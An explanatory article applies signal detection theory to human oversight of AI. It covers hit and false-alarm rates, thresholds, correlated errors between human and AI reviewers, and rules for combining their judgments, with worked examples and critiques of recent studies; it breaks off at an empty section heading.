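# Signal detection theory and complementary errors in human oversight of AI

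## Signal detection theory and the overseer's task

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Engineers and mathematicians developed it in the 1950s to pick signals out of noisy communication channels, and psychologists then used it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. Researchers have since applied it to airport baggage screeners, radiologists and, more recently, people who oversee AI.

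Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system does and can step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include tools for medicine and hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Much of the hope behind such rules is that a person and a machine, or two people checking the same case, will catch each other's errors. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how well each reviewer can tell good cases from bad ones, how readily each flags a case, and whether they tend to go wrong on the same cases.

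### Two distributions and a threshold

An overseer reads the outputs of an AI system, some of them harmful, and either flags each one or lets it through. Each output gives the overseer an overall impression of how bad it looks, which signal detection theory represents as a single number. Harmful outputs score higher on average, but the scores of both kinds vary and form overlapping bell curves, so some harmless outputs look worse than some harmful ones. The overseer sets a threshold and flags whatever scores above it.

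The overseer's decision has four possible outcomes. Flagging a harmful output is a hit, and letting one pass is a miss. Flagging a harmless output is a false alarm, and letting one pass is a correct rejection. The hit rate (H) is the share of harmful outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. In medicine, H is called sensitivity and 1 − F is called specificity.

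Signal detection theory can apply to an overseer who sees every word of a text, even though no signal is faint. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, a paper from NASA-sponsored research, point out that uncertainty can also come from overlapping categories. Someone who correctly reads that a person is 5 feet 6 inches tall still cannot be sure whether the person is a man or a woman. An operator who must decide from a gauge whether a cooling system is failing has the same difficulty, and so does a reader of AI outputs.

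Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together. A graph of one against the other, for every possible threshold, is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A reviewer who changes only the threshold slides along one curve, while a reviewer who gets better at telling the two kinds of output apart moves to a higher one. Two numbers describe the position:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

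c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the place of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them: zero is neutral, a positive value means fewer flags and a negative value more. (Many psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the medical term.)

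The counts from a worked example in Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* can be applied to an overseer who flags 47 of 60 harmful outputs and 21 of 60 harmless ones. The hit rate H is then 0.783 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.35, with z-values of 0.784 and −0.385. This gives d′ = 0.784 + 0.385 = 1.17 and c = −½(0.784 − 0.385) = −0.20, which indicates a slight bias toward flagging. Landy measures the criterion from the centre of the harmless curve and gets 0.385 for the same data; subtracting half of d′ from that figure gives c. The area under the ROC curve at this d′ is about 0.80, so an overseer shown one harmful and one harmless output side by side would pick the harmful one about four times in five.

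These formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, the calculated d′ changes with the threshold, and comparing a strict reviewer with a lenient one can be misleading. O'Brien and Feldman address this by asking for graded ratings of certainty instead of a yes or no, because each cut through the ratings gives another point on the ROC curve.

### What accuracy hides

Overall accuracy depends on both d′ and c. The overseer in the example is right on 86 of 120 outputs, or 72%. A colleague who is more reluctant to flag outputs might flag 39 of the 60 harmful ones and 13 of the 60 harmless ones. The colleague would also be right on 86 of 120, with the same d′ of 1.17, but c would be +0.20. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two, even though the colleague would let 21 harmful outputs through and the first overseer let through 13.

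Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found the same effect in real people. They asked 290 participants whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and another group could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed reliably between the groups, but the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that saw recommendations than among people working alone, so they said "present" on weaker evidence. Knowledge of the task was associated with higher d′ but did not protect against the shift. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, which may be too harsh. The baseline criterion was a very cautious 1.16, so the recommendations moved people towards neutral, and whether that does harm depends on how serious each kind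 of error is.

### Where the threshold should sit

The best threshold depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are bad, and on the costs of the two errors. It pays to flag an output when the impression it leaves is at least β\* times as likely to come from a harmful output as from a harmless one, where

β\* = [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

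The corresponding criterion is c\* = ln(β\*) / d′. Suppose 5% of outputs are harmful and the overseer has the d′ of 1.17 from the example.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β\* | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2.52 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.55 | 51% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.19 | −1.42 | 98% | 80% |

The top row counts both errors alike, so its threshold also maximises accuracy. An overseer with this d′ who uses it flags almost nothing and is right 95% of the time, but lets through 97% of the harmful outputs. In the bottom row, the overseer catches nearly all the harmful outputs but also flags four in five harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and reducing both requires a higher d′.

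Landy reports that when base rates or payoffs become lopsided, observers usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Baggage screening and mammography are hard in this way because the rarity of bombs and cancers favors a high threshold, while the harm of a miss favors a low one.

### Judging the case and checking the AI

So far the AI's output has itself been the case under review. Often, though, an AI system gives an answer about something else, such as whether a recorded heart sound is normal. The overseer can then face two questions: whether the heart sound is abnormal (judging the case) and whether the AI's label is wrong (checking the AI). If the AI labels a healthy heart abnormal and the physician says "normal", the physician has made a correct rejection in judging the case and a hit in checking the AI. The base rate for judging the case is the share of abnormal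 hearts, while the base rate for checking the AI is the AI's error rate. As the AI improves, its error rate falls, which raises the optimal threshold for objecting to it.

The AI's answer is also evidence about the case, so a person judging the case should take it into account. As *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out, the best policy is to use a lower threshold for cases the system has flagged and a higher one for the rest. With a base rate of 5% and a system that flags 80% of bad cases and 10% of good ones, about 30% of the flagged cases are bad, compared with only 1.2% of the others. Shifting the threshold after a recommendation is therefore not a fault in itself. Benk and Miller's result should worry designers because d′ did not rise. People who made good use of an adviser with independent information would have become better at telling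 true themes from false ones.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed treating oversight as checking the AI. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if people reliably detect the system's errors, which include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. In signal detection theory, a feature of the task, the system or the person may change how well the overseer can see errors (d′) or how much evidence the overseer wants before reporting one (c). Displaying the relevant evidence more clearly should raise d′, and a manager who punishes delays will probably raise c.

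The split matters in practice because telling people to be on their guard, a common remedy, is meant to change their threshold. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave 131 people mock AI advice on classifying images and told some of them to remain sceptical and review every piece of advice. These participants did worse than those given neutral instructions.

Detection is also only part of the overseer's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models monitoring as signal detection but also considers intervention, which requires authority and workable options. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. A high d′ is mainly evidence of knowledge, and an overseer who spots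 every error still can't prevent harm without the power to stop the system.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard checking can be. Forty-eight physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds with the help of an AI. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten sounds to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The base rate of errors rose from 10% to 100%, so participants should have greatly lowered their threshold for overriding the AI. But their accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's label, and their unaided accuracy held steady, so the sounds had not become harder. Afterwards, 12.5% of participants said unprompted that they had noticed the decline, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes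 in the system. In the later blocks, people with the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than people alone, so whether the oversight succeeded depends on which comparison is used.

### When the signal is in dispute

Langer and colleagues also consider unfair outputs, which, unlike heart sounds, have no right answer until the overseer chooses a standard of fairness to define what counts as a signal. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) retell Langer and colleagues' hiring example in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. An AI provider declares its system fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The ratio is 75%, so by the provider's standard there is a signal, and an overseer who raises no alarm has missed it. But the overseer may judge the process fair, since inviting one more woman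 would have closed the gap.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that the provider's standard would not legally bind the overseer, because EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistical thresholds than on context and judicial intuition. There is also no neutral standard to use instead. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, and give this as one reason compliance is hard to test.

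The theory is still useful for studying unfairness, but every d′ is relative to a standard of fairness. The same flag can be a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another. An overseer who applies a different definition with perfect consistency will score like one who cannot detect unfairness at all. The unit of review also changes, because a selection rate has to be calculated from a batch of decisions and cannot be found in a single rejection letter.

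### A warning about coding

Even where the right answer is clear, studies differ in what they call a hit. When a person checks an AI's work, the natural signal is an error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing people's use of AI at work, uses this coding, so correcting an unsupported statement is a hit and changing a true one is a false alarm. Others reverse the coding and count following correct advice as a hit, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond AI advice*, which re-analyses ten datasets of human decisions with and without AI.

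The reversal flips the sign of c but doesn't change d′. Across those datasets, people who had first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. If following correct advice counts as the hit, d′ is 0.43 and c is +0.63. If rejecting wrong advice counts as the hit, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 66%, so d′ is still 0.43 but c is −0.63. The same strong tendency to stick with one's own answer would therefore appear as a strict criterion in one paper and a lax one in another.

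### Error profiles and the both-wrong ceiling

d′ and c do not show which cases a reviewer gets wrong. A reviewer's error profile is the pattern of their errors by direction (misses or false alarms) and by type of case. Two profiles are complementary to the extent that the errors fall on different cases. If two reviewers are each right on 80 of 100 cases, the number that both get wrong, x, determines how many both get right and how many only one gets right.

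| | Reviewer B right | Reviewer B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A right** | 60 + x | 20 − x |
| **Reviewer A wrong** | 20 − x | x |

The reviewers' accuracy alone leaves x anywhere between 0 and 20. If their errors never coincide, x is 0 and at least one reviewer is always right. If the errors are independent, x is 4, because 20% of 20% is 4%. If both reviewers are wrong on exactly the same cases, x is 20 and the second reviewer adds nothing. Any rule that picks between the two answers must fail on those x cases, because both answers are wrong. In these three scenarios, the pair's accuracy can therefore be at most 100%, 96% and 80%, respectively.

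In Berger and colleagues' pooled figures, the AI was right in 77% of cases. In another 13%, the AI was wrong but the unaided person was right. Both were wrong in the remaining cases, about 10%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would therefore give an accuracy of about 90%.

A pair's accuracy can fall well short of its ceiling. Suppose the two overseers from the accuracy example, who have the same d′ and opposite criteria, form the same impression of every output and differ only in their thresholds. They then disagree on 16 of the 120 outputs, and one of them is right each time, so a perfect arbiter could raise accuracy from 72% to 78%. But in every disagreement the lenient overseer flags the output and the strict one passes it. Eight of the 16 outputs are harmful and eight are harmless, and the arbiter can't tell which from the overseers' answers. To improve accuracy,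 the arbiter would need evidence that neither overseer had.

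## How much a second reviewer can add when errors are correlated

Two reviewers who combine their observations can become better at telling bad cases from good ones, but the improvement depends on how correlated their errors are. In *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, Sorkin and Dai (1994) worked out the limit for an ideal group, which has the highest detection performance its members' abilities allow.

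### Shared and private noise

When several overseers review the same AI output, each one's impression of how bad it is reflects the truth plus two kinds of noise. Private noise, such as a lapse of attention, affects only one overseer. Shared noise affects all of them, as when a harmless text contains many threatening words. *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, a thesis by Hays (1995), sets out this model step by step and gives the example of an aircraft crew reading its engine gauges, where a second gauge adds nothing if it shows exactly the same information as the first.

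The evidence correlation, ρ, is the fraction of the total variance that comes from noise the reviewers share. It is also the correlation between two reviewers' impressions among harmful outputs alone, or among harmless outputs alone. Across all outputs, any two competent reviewers will often agree because both respond to the truth, and that agreement does no harm.

In the ideal group, every member reports a graded impression. The group multiplies each impression by a weight, adds up the results and flags the output if the total exceeds a criterion. When the noise is bell-shaped, no other method does better. For m reviewers, Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives the best weights and the resulting d′ as

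weight on reviewer i ∝ [1 + ρ(m − 1)] dᵢ − mρd̄

d′² = m Var(d) / (1 − ρ) + m d̄² / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

Here dᵢ is reviewer i's own d′, d̄ is the reviewers' average d′ and Var(d) is the variance. The first term of d′² comes from the differences between reviewers. Shared noise enlarges it, because subtracting one reviewer's impression from another's cancels the noise they share. The second term comes from the reviewers' average ability, and shared noise shrinks it, because averaging cannot remove an error that everyone makes.

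If all the reviewers are equally good, the first term disappears and d′ is √(m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]) times the individual value. Adding independent reviewers can raise d′ without limit, but for any positive ρ there is a ceiling of 1/√ρ times the individual value. If the reviewers' impressions correlate at 0.5, the ceiling is 1.41 times the individual value, so a committee of any size cannot do better than two independent reviewers.

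### Two reviewers

For two reviewers the formula becomes

d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

and the weights are proportional to d₁ − ρd₂ and d₂ − ρd₁. If the reviewers are equally good, the gain factor is √(2/(1 + ρ)), which is 1.41 at ρ = 0, 1.15 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.05 at ρ = 0.8. Take an overseer with a d′ of 1.17 and a neutral criterion, who is right on 72% of outputs when half of them are harmful. A second overseer of the same quality raises this to 80% if their noise is independent, but only to 75% at ρ = 0.5 and 73% at ρ = 0.8.

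Rearranging the formula shows where the gain comes from:

d′² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

The first reviewer contributes d₁² to the pair's squared d′. The second contributes only what remains after removing what the first reviewer's impression already predicts, so even an accurate second reviewer may add little. Hays cites Hogarth's suggestion that a group may gain from a new member who lowers the correlation, even if better candidates are available. The formula supports this. Suppose the first reviewer has a d′ of 2.0. Adding a second with a d′ of 1.8 and a ρ of 0.8 raises the pair's d′ to only 2.03, while adding an independent one with a d′ of 1.0 raises it to 2.24.

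### When the second reviewer is weaker

People and AI systems are rarely equally good at a task, so the unequal case matters most for oversight. The table shows results for a pair of reviewers with d′ values of 2.0 and 1.2. The second column gives the best weight for the weaker reviewer when the stronger reviewer's weight is 1. The last two columns show what happens if the pair instead uses the weights that would be best for independent reviewers, or a plain average.

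| ρ | Best weight on the weaker reviewer | d′ with the best weights | d′ with weights that ignore ρ | d′ with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.10 | 2.07 | 1.98 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.79 |
| 0.8 | −0.38 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

At ρ = 0.6 the weaker reviewer adds nothing. This happens whenever ρ equals d₂/d₁, here 1.2/2.0. The correlation would have this value if the weaker reviewer saw exactly what the stronger one saw, plus some independent noise.

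Past that point the best d′ rises again, but only because the weight on the weaker reviewer turns negative. Suppose threatening words in harmless texts mislead both reviewers, and the weaker one reacts strongly to such words but only faintly to real harm. If the weaker reviewer is more alarmed than one would expect from the stronger one's impression, threatening words are probably the cause. The ideal group would then treat that extra alarm as a reason *not* to flag the text. A group that can't use negative weights does best by ignoring the weaker reviewer, which keeps its d′ at 2.00.

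It is hard to imagine a hospital or an AI company giving a reviewer's judgment negative weight. Forecasters, who combine predictions with similar mathematics, mostly avoid negative weights too. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) trace these weights to high positive correlations between forecasts. They report in *Too similar to combine?* that forecasters usually ignore negative weights or set them to zero, which they think has merits but is not optimal. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* offers a good defence of the practice, noting that weighted averages designed to account for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly, largely because the estimated weights are unstable.

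For the same pair, if the true ρ is 0.6 but someone estimates it at 0.8 and uses the weights for 0.8, d′ falls to 1.86, below what the stronger reviewer achieves alone. In practice, it is therefore best to assume that a weaker reviewer is not worth adding once the correlation reaches d₂/d₁.

All of these figures assume that the reviewers share graded impressions. Yes-or-no votes carry less information, so pairs that exchange only votes will usually gain less.

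### A claimed impossibility

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim a stricter limit. They state a theorem that a team can be more accurate than its better member, which they call complementarity, only when the correlation between the two members' errors is below a critical value. Above that value, they say, no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can achieve complementarity.

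The error correlation, φ, is different from ρ. Each reviewer scores 1 on a case they get wrong and 0 on a case they get right, and φ is the correlation between the two reviewers' scores. It depends on their thresholds as well as their evidence. The lenient and strict overseers of the previous section formed identical impressions, so their ρ was 1, but their different thresholds put φ at only 0.67. The only gain open to them is about half a point of accuracy from moving to a neutral threshold, which either could do alone, so φ by itself would overstate how much they could help each other.

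Guo and colleagues give a formula for the critical value, which reduces to a²/(1 − a) when both members have the same accuracy a. They say the value is approximately a when accuracy is close to chance, and they illustrate the theorem with members who are right 80% of the time and need a φ below 0.8. They also remark that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder, so near-perfect members need an error correlation near zero.

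| Accuracy of each member | Critical φ from the formula | Critical φ from the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 8.10 | 0.90 |

These three statements do not agree. The formula and the approximation coincide only at 50%. Above about 62%, the formula gives a critical value greater than 1, and since no correlation can exceed 1, it rules nothing out. Both the formula and the approximation rise with accuracy, but the remark about near-perfect members can be true only if the critical value falls. According to a footnote, the formula applies only to members close to chance, and the threshold otherwise depends on d′ too. With that restriction, the large values in the table are not a problem, but the 80% illustration has no basis.

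The theorem also conflicts with the ideal group. In Guo and colleagues' model, confidence rises steadily with the evidence, so a rule that has the confidence scores can recover the graded impressions and add them up as Sorkin and Dai prescribe. For two equally good reviewers, this gives a gain at every ρ below 1. Guo and colleagues give the example of two radiologists, each 75% accurate, who cannot improve by combining if their φ is 0.80 but can if it is 0.40. With neutral thresholds and equal numbers of good and bad cases, a φ of 0.80 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.96, and the ideal combination is right 75.2% of the time. A φ of 0.40 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.62 and an accuracy of 77.3%. The radiologists can therefore improve even when φ is 0.80, though by so little that a hospital would be right not to pay for it.

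For unequal reviewers, the mismatch is in the opposite direction. With d′ values of 2.0 and 1.2, the classical gain vanishes at ρ = 0.6, but the formula's critical value is 1.8, so it allows a gain at any correlation. The paper's formula for the best possible team accuracy also fails a simple check. For two members who are each right 80% of the time and err independently, it gives 97.7%, which is above the 96% ceiling for any rule that, like the paper's, selects one of the two answers. The ideal group reaches 88%.

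The data that Guo and colleagues analyse are more useful than the theorem. They formed 4,000 human–AI pairs from a test in which people and image classifiers sorted pictures into 16 categories. The 2,153 pairs with error correlations below the critical value gained 4.2 percentage points on average over their better member. The other 1,847 gained 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8. These results are good evidence that gains shrink as errors become more correlated, which the classical model also predicts. They cannot show that gains are impossible above a threshold, because the small gains in the radiologist example fall well within the interval. Guo and colleagues also suggest that most human–AI pairs exceed the threshold, and that this is why such teams so often fail to beat their better member. But they did not measure error correlations in the studies that reported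 those failures.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The ideal group knows ρ and adjusts its weights, but a physician reading an AI's recommendation usually doesn't know how much of it rests on test results the physician has already seen. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it is not, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

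In one of their examples, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do and their evidence is independent, it is 83%. But if the AI has only reprocessed what the physician saw and always gives the same answer, its agreement adds no information. The chance is still 6.5%, though a physician who neglects the correlation will believe it is 83%.

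In the general model, a person estimates a quantity, such as the severity of an illness, and the loss is the squared error. The person and the AI each average some of a large number of equally informative cues, with some overlap. The precision of each source, τ_H for the person and τ_A for the AI, is one divided by the variance of its noise, and τ₀ is the precision of the person's prior knowledge. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The evidence correlation is ρ = λ√(τ_A/τ_H), which equals λ when the person and the AI are equally precise.

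Someone who understands the overlap can separate out the new part of the AI's signal, and can never be worse off on average for having seen it. For someone who ignores the overlap, the expected loss is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is what the loss would be if the sources really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Without the AI, the person's loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Comparing the two shows that the AI helps exactly when

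τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H)

If the person has fewer than half of the AI's cues, the right-hand side is negative and even a very weak AI helps. If the person has more than half, a weak AI does harm, and the more cues the two share, the better the AI has to be to help. In the next table, all three precisions are 1, so the person alone and the AI alone each have a loss of 0.50.

| Overlap λ | Loss if the person allows for overlap | Loss if the person ignores it |
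|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Complementarity also requires the assisted person to beat the AI, which limits how good the AI can be. With τ₀ and τ_H still at 1 and an overlap of two thirds, the AI's precision must be between 0.67 and 1.11 times the person's. Below that range the person does better alone, and above it the AI does. At an overlap of three quarters or more, no level of AI precision achieves complementarity. Amin and colleagues conclude that improving AI will eventually make it best to leave the person out, unless people get better at using it. That condition matters because, in their model, a person who handles overlap correctly never does worse than the AI alone.

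In the table, the person and the AI are equally precise, so a person who ignores the correlation still weights them correctly relative to each other. The mistake is to trust the two together too much and prior knowledge too little. In a yes-or-no review, prior knowledge means the base rate, so this mistake would misplace the threshold but leave d′ unchanged. If the two sources differ in quality, ignoring the correlation also lowers d′. For the earlier pair with d′ values of 2.0 and 1.2, weights that ignore the correlation make the pair worse than its stronger member once ρ exceeds about 0.41, well below the zero-gain point of 0.6.

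The cue model also suggests when negative weights could arise, which requires ρ to exceed the zero-gain point. If both sources average equally good cues, ρ never exceeds that point and reaches it only when one source has all of the other's cues. For ρ to go higher, the weaker source must share the stronger one's misleading cues and use the good ones poorly.

How far the model applies depends on λ, which Amin and colleagues do not measure. They argue that λ stays roughly constant as AI improves, because a better system draws more cues from the same accessible pool. New sensors or a change in what physicians look at would alter λ. The model also assumes that the person knows how accurate each source is. Experiments are needed to test whether real people neglect correlation to this degree, although Sorkin's did show a small bias towards sources whose parts agree with one another.

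### Using an AI of unknown quality

People often don't know how accurate an AI is on the task in front of them. A scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of 100 experiments, but has to run the experiments to find out whether the predictions were right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who knows how good their own forecasts are, and how those forecasts relate to the AI's, but is unsure how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. Byun and Wilder ask when this person can be certain of doing better with the AI than without it, whichever of the plausible accuracies is correct.

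If the person knows the AI's accuracy, almost any new information helps. They take the part of the AI's forecast that their own does not predict and add it with the right weight, positive or negative. Under uncertainty they must at least know the sign. Byun and Wilder show that a rule with a positive weight on the AI is certain to help if and only if

γ < δ × (noise variance of the person's forecasts / total variance of those forecasts)

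where δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and γ is the highest plausible covariance between the two forecasters' errors. Suppose a quarter of the variance in the person's forecasts is noise and δ is 0.4. The errors may then have a covariance of no more than 0.1. If errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ will do. If they are positively correlated, the condition favours a better AI or a worse person, so that, as Byun and Wilder put it, relying on the AI begins to look like automation.

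This is the classical zero-gain point again. In the notation of the two-reviewer formula, the condition is that the AI's d′ must be greater than ρ times the person's d′ in the worst plausible case. A person who can't tell which side of that point they are on doesn't know whether the AI's extra alarm is a reason to flag or not to flag. Byun and Wilder extend the result to yes-or-no decisions with a rule that overrides the person only when doing so is safe across all plausible accuracies.

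The first test on real forecasts used 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions on subjects such as market prices and political violence. The correlation between the human forecasters' errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.963. The second test used 43 social science survey experiments, for which people and the smaller GPT-5-mini had predicted the size of the effects. The correlation between their errors was 0.216.

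The first figure cannot be used as ρ in the two-reviewer formula because it correlates numerical errors across both events that happened and events that did not. For example, two forecasters might give an average probability of 70% to events that happen and 30% to events that don't, with independent noise of 15 percentage points. Both are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. If half the events happen, their errors correlate at 0.80 even though ρ is zero.

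The ForecastBench errors are also strangely high. The mean squared error was 0.514 for the human forecasters and 0.451 for GPT-5, while answering 50% to every question would give an error of at most 0.25. A simple rescaling of the human forecasts cut their error to 0.154. Much of the correlation may therefore come from a scale or coding problem that both sets of forecasts share, and it is weak evidence about whether the model knew things that people did not.

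Byun and Wilder also tried to reduce the correlation by changing the model's instructions, for example by asking it to predict and correct human errors or to reason differently from people. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and dataset turned a positive correlation negative. In that case, they told GPT-5-mini to predict against the typical forecaster on the survey experiments. The correlation fell from 0.216 to −0.338, and the model's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351. The error of the person and model combined still fell slightly, from 0.00510 to 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for the rescaled human forecasts alone. The model was therefore more useful as a second opinion despite being less accurate, as the formula allows. These results are for particular models and prompts, and newer models may behave differently. Byun and Wilder think that training a model to complement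 people is more promising than prompting it to.

### What ρ is in practice

Signal detection theory predicts the effect of a given ρ, but ρ itself has to be estimated from data. This requires graded ratings from both reviewers on the same cases, and the true status of each case, so that the correlation can be calculated separately for good and bad cases. Most organisations record only yes-or-no decisions, which give φ. Converting φ to ρ requires assumptions about the thresholds and the shape of the noise, like those behind the radiologist figures above.

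Even with the right data, the estimate of ρ may be too imprecise to use. Suppose a company has both reviewers' ratings for 60 harmful outputs and finds a ρ of 0.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.74. For the pair with d′ values of 2.0 and 1.2, the weaker reviewer's ratings should get a positive weight at the low end of that interval and a negative weight at the high end. If 5% of outputs are harmful, collecting those 60 cases means reviewing about 1,200 outputs. Harmless outputs are plentiful and could narrow the estimate, but only if the correlation is the same for harmful and harmless outputs. The model assumes this, but it may not be true.

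A value of ρ measured on one kind of case may also not hold for another. Byun and Wilder learned weights for combining human and AI forecasts from all topics but one, then applied them to the omitted topic. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, the squared error was about six times as high as with weights learned on that topic, but for experiments on gender norms it was slightly lower. An organisation that measures ρ on last year's cases would therefore have to check it again when the cases change, and also when it replaces either reviewer, which may happen every few months with AI systems.

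## How combination rules and decision thresholds change the result

The ideal group adds up graded impressions, but most reviewers report only a yes or a no. A case that a reviewer almost flagged then looks the same as one that raised no suspicion. The rule for combining the separate answers into one decision also changes both the pair's threshold and its d′.

### Two reviewers who answer yes or no

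A pair of reviewers can flag a case when at least one of them flags it (the either-flags rule) or only when both do (the both-flag rule). *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) traces both rules to work by Pollack and Madans in 1964.

Two independent reviewers with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion each catch 77% of bad cases and raise false alarms on 23% of good ones. They both miss the same bad case with probability 0.23 × 0.23, or about 0.05, so flagging a case when either reviewer does catches 95% of bad cases. They both pass the same good case with probability 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.60, so this rule also flags 40% of good cases. Requiring both reviewers to flag a case catches 60% of bad cases and flags 5% of good ones.

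| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Either-flags rule | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.88 | −0.69 |
| Both-flag rule | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.88 | +0.69 |

The pair could reach a d′ of 2.12 by combining graded impressions, so combining yes-or-no answers keeps about three fifths of the possible gain. Yet if half the cases are bad, a single reviewer and a pair using either rule are each correct 77.3% of the time, because each rule gains as much accuracy on one kind of case as it loses on the other.

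The reviewers have to change their thresholds to turn the higher d′ into higher accuracy. Under the either-flags rule, both should become stricter. At a c of 0.52 each, the pair is right 82% of the time, compared with 86% for the ideal group. Neither reviewer needs to be stricter than the other. Irving and Tsitsiklis (1992) proved in *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection* that two independent observers with bell-shaped noise lose nothing by using the same decision rule.

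The base rate also matters. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) note that the both-flag rule, which they call "diagnostic skepticism", may do better when bad cases are rare, while the either-flags rule, or "diagnostic alertness", may do better when they are common. In the example, with a base rate of 5%, the both-flag pair is right 93% of the time and the either-flags pair 62%. But accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight. In 1,000 such cases, switching from both-flag to either-flags catches 17.5 more of the 50 bad cases and adds 333 false alarms, or 19 for each extra case caught. A hospital that would accept more than 19 false alarms to avoid one missed cancer should therefore prefer the either-flags rule, even though cancers are rare.

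### Correlation on bad cases and on good cases

The calculations so far assume independent reviewers. When reviewers' impressions are correlated, the result depends on whether the correlation is among bad cases or good ones. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues worked this out for an AI and a radiologist in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026). In their "rule-out" arrangement, the radiologist never sees the cases the AI passes, so a case counts as positive only if both flag it. In the "rule-in" arrangement, every case the AI flags counts as positive without further review, so a case counts as positive if either flags it.

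A stronger correlation among diseased cases provably improves the rule-out ROC curve, while a stronger correlation among healthy cases worsens it. For rule-in, both effects reverse. The same pattern holds if the two reviewers with a d′ of 1.5 keep their neutral thresholds.

| ρ among bad cases | ρ among good cases | d′, either-flags | d′, both-flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
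| 0 | 0.5 | 2.02 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.51 | 2.02 |

If a pair flags a text whenever either reviewer does, it misses a harmful text only when both reviewers miss it, so it does worse when they miss the same ones. Overlap in false alarms helps, because two false alarms on the same harmless text count as only one error for the pair. Two reviewers who both wrongly flag harmless texts containing threatening words may therefore work quite well together under this rule, provided they miss different harmful texts.

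### When reviewers rely on each other

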